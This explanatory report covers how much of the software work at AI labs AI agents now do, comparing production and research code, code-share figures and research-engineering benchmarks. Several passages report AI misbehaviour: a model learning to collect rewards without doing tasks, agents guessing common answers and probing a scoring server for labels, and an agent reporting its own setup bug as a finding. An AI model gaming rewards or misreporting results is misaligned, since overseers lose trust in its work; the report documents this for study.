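# How far AI can automate software engineering: production systems and research code

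## How does production software differ from research code?

Software engineering means building programs and keeping them useful as their users, hardware and libraries change. Writing code is one part of that work, and its share depends on what the code is for. People write research code to answer a question or run an experiment. Few people use it, and they often discard it afterwards. Outside users depend on production software, so someone has to keep it working, secure and adaptable for as long as they use it.

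The distinction matters more now that coding agents exist. These AI systems read and edit a codebase (all the code behind a program), run commands and tests, and continue until they judge the task done. Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced* cites a statement by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production systems in a recent month. The same explainer compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to running a public service that thousands of people rely on. The share of code an AI wrote is not enough to show how much of the engineering it did.

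Researchers track AI agents mainly with two measures. Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it in the same time. Time horizon is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both depend on what counts as "done", which differs greatly between an experiment and a product.

### One script on its way to millions of users

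Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to know whether a chatbot improves when training rewards it for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. She writes a script of a few hundred lines that reads a file of ratings, trains a small model on them, and prints its score next to that of a model trained without them. When the script crashes on a malformed row, she deletes the row and starts again. The script runs only on her machine, and nobody opens it again after she gets her answer by Friday.

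OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward signal of this kind to ChatGPT in April 2025. To put such a signal into production, engineers have to add nearly everything the script lacks. A service cannot stop for a malformed row, so they need error handling that specifies, for each possible failure, whether the program retries, skips the item or raises an alarm. They also need tests, and they need security because the ratings come from strangers, some of whom will try to steer the model by rating in bulk.

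Privacy matters because each rating belongs to a user's conversation. In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI reported that the bug may also have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI had not written the library, but it had to take ChatGPT offline and answer for the bug.

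Serving many users changes how software is designed. ChatGPT serves about 800 million users from Postgres, a standard database program. Stanford's *How Postgres Handles OpenAI's 800 Million Users* explains that one copy of the database accepts all changes, while dozens of read-only copies answer queries. This works because users' requests mostly read data rather than change it. A feature that records a rating at every click adds load to the copy that accepts changes, and adding more read-only copies does not reduce that load.

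Production software often has to keep working for years. *Software Engineering at Google* defines software engineering as "programming integrated over time" and estimates that the lifespan of code varies by a factor of roughly 100,000, from minutes to decades. Over a decade, nearly everything a program depends on changes, which isn't a concern for a script used for an hour. The book also describes Hyrum's Law: once an interface has enough users, they will depend on all of its observable behavior, whatever the documentation promises. It does no harm if the researcher's script happens to read ratings in a certain order, but if the service does, another team's code may come to rely on that order, and a seemingly harmless speed-up two years later would then break that code.

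In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system to estimate how much more work production software takes than a debugged program that its own author can run. A product that anyone can run, repair and extend takes at least three times as much work, because someone must generalize the program's inputs, build a large bank of test cases and write the documentation. Fitting a program into a larger system also takes at least three times as much work as leaving it to stand alone. It must match precisely defined interfaces, stay within limits on memory and computer time, and pass tests alongside the other components, in combinations whose number grows very quickly. A product that is also part of a larger system takes nine times as much work, so a program that took a researcher one week would take nine weeks.

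Brooks called this estimate a rule of thumb and gave no data for it. His list omits privacy rules, staged releases and night shifts, so nine may well be too low for an online service. If nine is right, the bare program is a ninth of the cost, so a tool that only wrote the program, even instantly, would save about 11%. Any further saving depends on how much of the other eight ninths AI can do.

### The path of a change

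A live product changes all the time. For example, the team behind the rating feature might decide that ratings from deleted accounts should no longer count. The work begins with a specification, a statement of what the software should do, including in awkward cases such as when a model has already been trained on those ratings. An engineer or a coding agent then writes the code and its tests. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the correct one. A unit test covers a single function, and an end-to-end test runs the whole product as a user would. Tests are the most common form of automatic check, which is any test, measurement or proof that an agent can use to find out whether its work is right without a person looking.

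The author submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that others check before it is merged into the shared code. In code review, a person or an AI system reads the pull request and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes. Meanwhile, an automated system called continuous integration builds the program with the change and runs the tests.

Engineers usually release merged code to users in stages. They try it first on a private copy of the service ("staging") and then on a small group of real users (a "canary" release). An O'Reilly article recommends starting with 1% of users, watching the dashboards and rolling back (restoring the previous version) fast. Once the code is in operation, monitoring software measures the live system continuously, and an on-call engineer answers its alarms at any hour. An incident is a failure or degradation that someone must diagnose and repair.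 Henderson also lists launch approval and post-mortems, which are written inquiries into incidents, among Google's practices in *Software Engineering at Google*.

Bugs still get through these checks. On March 15, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new cluster of Redis, a fast storage program, and set the maximum number of connections incorrectly. The error didn't show up in staging or the canary release because only full traffic produced enough connections to reach the limit.

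Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a subtler case. The company had changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own daily use, and the company took more than a week to find the cause.

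OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used the thumbs-up signal, also failed. Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, and an A/B test, which compares a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. The evaluation and A/B test results looked good. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. OpenAI released the update over two days and noticed problems with the model's behavior over the weekend. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In the company's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal. So the product could have failed even if the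 researcher's script had given a correct answer, for the reason Brooks gave about combinations of components.

The tooling around production code is a burden, but it also helps coding agents. Haidar (2026) points out in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* that programmers spent decades building tools for recording, testing and releasing code, and that agents now benefit from them. A production codebase with thousands of tests gives an agent more feedback than a script with none. But the tools don't specify what the software should do, or decide whether to launch it when the metrics look fine and two experienced testers are uneasy.

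### What an availability target allows

Companies state how dependable a service must be as an availability target, the share of time for which it has to work. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% leaves 43.2 minutes for failure. Engineers speak of "nines", and each additional nine cuts the allowance to a tenth, as Google's *Embracing Risk* explains. These values come from Google's *Availability Table*:

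| Target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Downtime allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 days | 18.25 days |
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 3.65 days |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.76 hours |
| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 52.6 minutes |
| 99.999% | 25.9 seconds | 5.26 minutes |

With 43 minutes, an on-call engineer can wake up, find the faulty release and undo it, provided this happens once a month. Four minutes is too short for that, so the system has to detect the fault and recover mostly by itself. A research script that fails one time in twenty is a perfectly good script, whereas a service that is down a twentieth of the time loses a day and a half every month. (Small error rates matter for AI agents as well, since they compound over the steps of a long task.)

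For services that can fail partially, Google recommends measuring the share of operations that fail instead of uptime. A service that handles a billion requests a day with a 99.99% success rate still fails 100,000 of them. Neither measure covers the quality of the responses, so a version of ChatGPT that flattered every user would still count as fully available.

### Three kinds of code at an AI lab

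Research infrastructure falls between a researcher's experimental script and consumer products like ChatGPT and Claude Code. It consists of the shared systems that experiments and training runs depend on, such as training clusters and data pipelines. A script can be held to relaxed standards, but research infrastructure needs most of what a product needs, even though only the lab's own staff use it.

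One reason is money. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do the computing, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Leaving such a cluster idle for one hour wastes almost two years of a single chip's time. Another reason is that many people build on the same code, so a fault in a shared data pipeline spoils everyone's experiments at once. The code also stays in use after any one project ends. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, call AI training systems "critical production infrastructure", and an Anthropic job advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, RL Environments*, lists owning the "operational health" of one such pipeline as a duty.

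That pipeline handles reinforcement learning environments, which are scored practice tasks from which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and traces several faults to "messy code accumulating over time". The company took measures that product engineers would recognize. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. Engineers rebuilt the system around an agreed specification, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Two months before the freeze, it had also rolled back its Mythos Preview model, discarding three days of training after finding signs that the model was learning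 to collect rewards without doing the tasks.

### Experiments that run and are wrong

Most of these demands don't apply to research code, but silent bugs are a particular danger in it. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes silent bugs, which leave a program running but make its output wrong, from crash bugs, which stop the program or hang it. Machine learning is unusually prone to silent bugs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) that a misconfigured neural network will usually still train but "silently work a bit worse".

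Suppose the script shuffles the answers and the ratings separately, so that each thumbs-up is paired with a random answer. Nothing crashes, the score comes out slightly lower, and the researcher concludes that the idea does not work. An experiment has no users to complain when something goes wrong, as a product does, so people go on to choose their next experiments based on the false result. Separate shuffling is one of the real bugs that *torchtest2* (2026) examines. Of 27 silent bugs in two small collections, 21 could not be detected by a tool that tests only the model, mostly because they were in the code around the model.

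Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code caused 32% of them, training frameworks another 32%, and mathematical routines, hardware, compilers and other factors the rest. Their main case is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model that Hugging Face trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. Several GPUs held full copies of certain small layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. A bug capped the size of updates for the first copy only, so the copies drifted apart. The loss, the measure of a model's error that researchers watch during training, looked normal. The developers noticed after 10 days, while investigating something else, and needed 9 more to repair the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the drifted copies after 4,000 steps raised the loss on test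 data by 4.67%, enough to ruin an experiment looking for a gain of a few percent.

Newer tools have not made the problem rare. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system used at Amazon that found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five recent models, 32 of them silent. In one, training skipped the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned to stop. In another, the weights were in a number format with only two or three significant digits, so small updates were rounded away. The loss looked normal, but 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed did not. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed every check on the run as a whole.

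Checks that compared each part with a trusted reference, such as the model's official release, were the first to find 29 of the 32 problems. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, fixed rules decide whether each one passes, and a person confirms every problem. This works for loading a model or formatting its data, where the right answer is known in advance. But there is no reference answer for whether thumbs-up ratings improve a chatbot, and deciding whether to believe the script's number takes research judgment, which is the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

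## How much of the code at AI labs do AI systems write?

AI systems write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and probably at OpenAI too. The best-documented numbers come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on whether AI could come to design its own successors. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions.

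### Anthropic's 80% and the argument over 90%

The 80% is the share of lines merged to production by Anthropic's staff that the company can attribute to Claude. Before Claude Code was released as a research preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers its count conservative, because its attribution system has gaps and because the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed either. People may therefore write well under a fifth of the lines by hand.

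This care over definitions follows an earlier dispute. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim. Redwood, an AI safety organization, drew on Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees to estimate that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines company-wide, and 90% on a minority of teams. Redwood thought the share would be closer to 90% if the total included throwaway research code, such as scripts run only once.

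Redwood also argued that the share is a poor measure of automation even when it is accurate. AI makes low-value code very easy to produce, so its share can rise a lot while useful output rises only a little. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code. One reader of the post found that hard to believe because developers at a good company answer for the code they submit. The reader said a gain below about 4x would be surprising. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the share in an official document and state exactly what it included.

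Anthropic has since done much of this. By February it had told Fortune (2026) that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code, too wide a range to be conclusive. The June essay defined its figure and explained that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, which is the distinction Redwood had drawn. On the stricter count, Anthropic had still not shown that Amodei's prediction of 90% had come true fourteen months after he made it, though "more than 80%" doesn't rule it out. The company's August Risk Report was vaguer, attributing a "large majority" of merged production code to Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

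### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) points out that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines, or that it had some part in 80% of the coding work, for example by completing a line or drafting something that a person then revised. Brockman's remark that it is hard to know what percentage AI is *not* writing fits the looser meaning better. A few weeks earlier, he had said that around December 2025 models went from handling about 20% of typical engineering tasks to about 80%. That figure doesn't measure the share of code AI writes, because engineers may still do by hand some tasks that a model could do.

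OpenAI reports that Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) generated inside the company each week. This is Codex's share of the output of AI tools, so it excludes code that people type themselves and includes what Codex produces for users in the legal and finance departments. The Next Web adds that OpenAI did not address whether it encourages employees to use Codex, which it also sells.

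Google (2026) says 75% of its new code is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous fall. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). This measure excludes suggestions that engineers threw away, but it doesn't distinguish a line that an engineer began and an autocomplete tool finished from a file that an agent wrote alone, which is far more automated. Engineers may also approve code that didn't save them time. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff who joke that the AI codes badly and makes their jobs harder. Memes are weak evidence, but the complaint could be true even if AI generates most of the new code.

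| Company | Share | Period | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude |
| OpenAI | roughly 80% | Spring 2026 | Unclear: lines AI wrote, or work in which AI took part |
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |

The table supports the claim that Anthropic is not the only company where AI writes most new code, but the definitions differ too much to rank the companies.

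### Ninety percent of the lines, a third less time

Suppose an engineer adds a data export feature to a live product. The feature takes 1,000 lines of code and would take her 30 hours without AI. With a coding agent, she writes 100 of those lines herself. The hours are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 6 | 7 |
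| Writing the code | 12 | 1 |
| Testing and debugging | 7 | 6 |
| Review and release | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 20 |

The agent wrote 90% of the lines, and her total time fell by a third, which is an uplift of 1.5. Her writing time fell from twelve hours to one. Specification took slightly longer, because she had to put into words decisions she would otherwise have made while typing. Review also took longer, because she had not written the code herself. If the agent also wrote the last 100 lines, bringing its share to 100%, she would save one more hour and still need 19.

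Suppose a researcher's experimental script takes an hour to plan, eight hours to write and an hour to check. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, again by producing 90% of the lines, the total falls from ten hours to three, an uplift of 3.3x from the same share of code. So Redwood's guess of less than 2x could be right even if nobody merges bad code, contrary to what its reader supposed, as long as writing code was a modest part of the job to begin with.

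Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found a split of labor similar to the one in the example. People typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

Line counts can also mislead because they include code of little use. Suppose the engineer spends one more hour having the agent build a 1,000-line dashboard that nobody much needs. AI's share of the code rises to 95%, and her output per hour, measured in lines, is now nearly three times what it was without AI, but the export feature is no better.

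### What eight times as much code implies

Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The eightfold figure compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The introduction to the same essay gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would include 2025, when output was already rising. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality.

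Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to estimate the size of the overstatement. Kwa (2026) treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. In the simplest economic model of such a combination, called Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If coding took half the time and AI gives no help with the other half, eight times the code yields an uplift of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Kwa is unsure about the half. At 30% the same formula gives only 1.9.

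The estimated uplift depends little on how useful extra code is without extra ideas. Kwa tested this with a more general model, in which a parameter sets how easily code can substitute for other work, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range because researchers reallocate their time. If code substitutes poorly for other work, they soon have enough of it and spend little time coding. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding about 23 times faster per hour, and they spend the time this frees on the rest of their research. If code substitutes well, they spend most of the day on it, and a speedup of about five is enough to reach eight times the output. If code and other work were useful only in fixed proportions, researchers would have no reason to more than double their code, however fast coding became. Anthropic's staff far more than doubled theirs,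 which is evidence against a strict bottleneck outside coding, as long as they only write code that is worth their time.

That condition is doubtful. Kwa says people at METR have produced barely useful work, such as building a visualizer for the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Writing code with AI is also fun, so people may do more of it than their research needs. AI may also take more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers were allowed to use AI on some randomly chosen tasks and not on others. Their code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long on the tasks where AI was allowed.

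Kwa's more cautious model assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. Also correcting for wordiness, by a factor of 1.83, lowers this to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The estimate also assumes that a count covering everyone who contributes code to Anthropic accurately describes its researchers.

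Epoch AI, a research group, studied OpenAI's public Codex repository by estimating hours of work rather than counting lines of code. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch told the models that a 500-line renaming is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. It then added up the estimated hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, the daily total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

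No one could do that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have contributed a great deal on those days. But the three models' estimates often differed, and for the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The 2% for 2025 amounts to about two days out of 101. In the latest quarter, three-quarters of the working days contained less than 12 hours' worth of work. Epoch treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

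### Session success and staff polls

Anthropic's 76% is Claude Code's success rate on open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer looks like. The other three grades of task are trivial, routine and substantial. The open-ended rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. A Claude model judges each session and marks it a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

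In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally have taken two to three days.

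In that case anyone could see whether the jobs had stopped crashing, but the judge often has less evidence. If the user misses a silent bug, the session contains no correction to count against the agent. The judge may also miss the same errors as the model it grades. Anthropic warns that shifts in what people ask for can change the rates in the short term. A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the rates cover finished sessions, and a code change can fail much later.

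*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive for it, up from a 20% gain a year earlier. Merged pull requests per engineer had risen 67% with the adoption of Claude Code. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, which makes it hard to say how much time Claude saved. Some people spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, partly because they had to debug and understand code they had not written.

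By March 2026 the reported gains were much larger. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as with no AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extras such as unneeded dashboards. Anthropic still expects the true figure was somewhat lower; many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. Developers also overestimated AI's help in METR's 2025 experiment, believing it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

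METR also criticized a different staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February 2026 Risk Report. It concluded that the results were little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The March poll was larger, but getting calibrated answers is still difficult. The two larger polls, which gave 1.5x and 4x, don't form a clean trend because the earlier one included engineers from across the company and the later one only research teams. In August 2026 Anthropic still judged that its research as a whole was not moving twice as fast as it would without AI, Benzinga reports. Individual researchers could still have a higher uplift, because research also depends on computing power.

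### Research code and product code in one total

None of the company-wide shares separates research code from product code. Anthropic's 80% comes closest because it excludes unmerged scripts and experiments, but merged code can include research infrastructure as well as products, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. The eightfold increase also combines research and product work. The 4x estimate comes only from research teams, so dividing one number by the other would not show how much of the extra code was useful.

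Some evidence suggests that AI took over research code first. In the 2025 interviews, one employee said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude", while conceptually difficult work and design problems did not. The higher share that Anthropic's leaders cite when they include scripts also suggests this, although they may be counting more loosely. In June, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, told Fortune (2026) that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code". Claude Code is production software, so AI isn't writing only experimental code. Its developers also use it all day, so they may notice its faults sooner than the developers of a payment system would.

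Without a breakdown by research and production, these numbers can't show whether AI does more of the work in research than in production, or which of the two is speeding up faster. A lab where AI writes 80% of both kinds of code will report 80%. So will a lab where AI writes 95% of the code for training and experiments but only half of the code for live services, if training and experiments make up two-thirds of its lines.

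## How well do AI agents do research engineering?

AI agents can now run most experiments a researcher specifies, and they often beat skilled people at improving a number that a computer can measure. They are much worse at inventing methods and judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

The thumbs-up experiment involves all four kinds of work. Writing and running the script that compares the two models is carrying out a specified experiment. Adjusting the training until the score rises is improving a measured quantity. Finding a better way to learn from ratings would be inventing a method. Deciding whether thumbs-up ratings are worth studying and whether to believe the result takes research judgment. Epoch AI divides the work into over sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

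The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

### Carrying out a specified experiment

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The agent has to install the right software libraries, run the programs and find the answers in the output. *AI R&D Automation*, an online summary, reports that GPT-4o scored 21.5% in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores are close to the maximum. But CORE-Bench is an easy case, because the agent doesn't have to choose the experiment or write the code for it.

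*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much harder task. The agents worked on research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so they could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling AI models, rented GPUs and web access. It used Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and start helper agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

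The reviewers rejected both papers, but the engineering worked. The agents surveyed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle a person had to remove was a bug in OpenClaw itself. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

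The agents' code had the usual faults of research code. A single script reproduced all the results, but the agent had scattered its work across many folders, which Kirgis and colleagues say is also common in academic research. In one run, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the code repository. This didn't stop the experiments from running, but a leaked token for a live service could let an intruder in.

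OpenAI announced a more ambitious demonstration in July 2026. It said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The Decoder describes the prompt as fairly underspecified, so the agent presumably had to work out many of the steps. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model doesn't mention this work, which makes it hard to judge how much the researchers contributed.

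Even a well-specified experiment can have a silent bug, which makes the results wrong without causing a crash, and agents don't always notice. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organization's daily work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who knew the field would probably have suspected a problem with the setup.

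### Improving a measured quantity

Agents do best when a program can score every attempt. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

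The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against expecting a 52x speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because every model starts from the same code. The human figure covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show how far a person could get in a month.

People working with agents also benefit from newer models on this kind of task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. This was a pilot with only one task. It measured the gain from switching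 to a better model, so the result can't be compared with estimates of uplift over working without AI.

#### Agents that supervise a stronger model

The most ambitious of these projects was about supervision. AI companies may one day have to train models that are more capable than the people or systems checking them. Researchers study this problem by letting a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They measure success as the "performance gap recovered":

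$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $s$ is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's own score, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a strong model that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap.

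Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on it in parallel, sharing their findings. Anthropic reports that they recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

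The qualification "this kind of research" matters because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and it held up unevenly on new tasks. An online summary of the project, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, gives a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics but only 0.47 for reviewing code, where the right answer is less clear-cut. According to the same summary, agents also found tricks that can raise a score without showing anyone how to supervise a stronger model. One guessed the most common answer to mathematics questions, and another probed the scoring server for the correct labels.

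In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten failures in the behavior of small open models. The failures, such as deception and sycophancy, can be measured with public benchmarks. The agents had to preserve the models' general abilities, and they found a fix for all ten failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

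The human figure is an average over ideas that experienced researchers proposed, while the agents could test and revise their methods many times. The comparison therefore shows how much repeated testing can achieve, not that agents have better ideas. These fixes generalized better than the supervision method, working on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Even those larger models were probably far smaller than the ones companies sell.

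#### A contest with a strong human record

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* compares 18 models over 153 runs, the longest lasting more than eight days. The task, taken from a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, is to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights at each step, but had no internet access. They started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600.

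Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record. It had closed only about 41% after one day, so about half of its progress came from continuing to work after that. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%, and the somewhat older GPT-5.5 8.1%.

Almost all the models found the same winning ideas but differed mainly in how carefully they experimented. Training results vary with the random numbers that start each run, so a single run can make a good idea look bad. Weaker models discarded ideas after one run or took their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice missed a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the training recipe had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes in which each change made training worse alone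 but the two together improved it.

Agents have thus beaten people in some of these tests and lost to them in others. The amount of human work behind each comparison explains part of the difference:

| Task | Agents | People | Work behind the human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 52x | 4x | One researcher, four to eight hours |
| Supervising a stronger model | 97% of gap | 23% of gap | Two researchers, about a week |
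| Reducing deception | 85% of gap | 20% of gap | Ideas proposed by experienced researchers |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 2,726 steps | 2,600 steps | Public contest |
| Post-training small models (PostTrainBench) | 25–28% | 51% | Professionally tuned models |

The last row gives spring 2026 scores from *AI R&D Automation*, so newer models may do better. Agents won where people had spent a few hours or days, or had only proposed ideas, but lost to results that people had refined through longer work or competition. Companies mostly want to improve systems that their own experts have already tuned, so the last two rows are probably closer to an AI lab's work.

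### Inventing a method

No agent in the Prime Intellect experiment produced a fundamentally new method. All the winning techniques resembled ones in the published literature. Combining known ideas is enough to win a speedrun, and much useful research does the same, but the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can invent a new method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI set the target using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. A model would succeed if it matched SDPO's improvement, even with a different technique.

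GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

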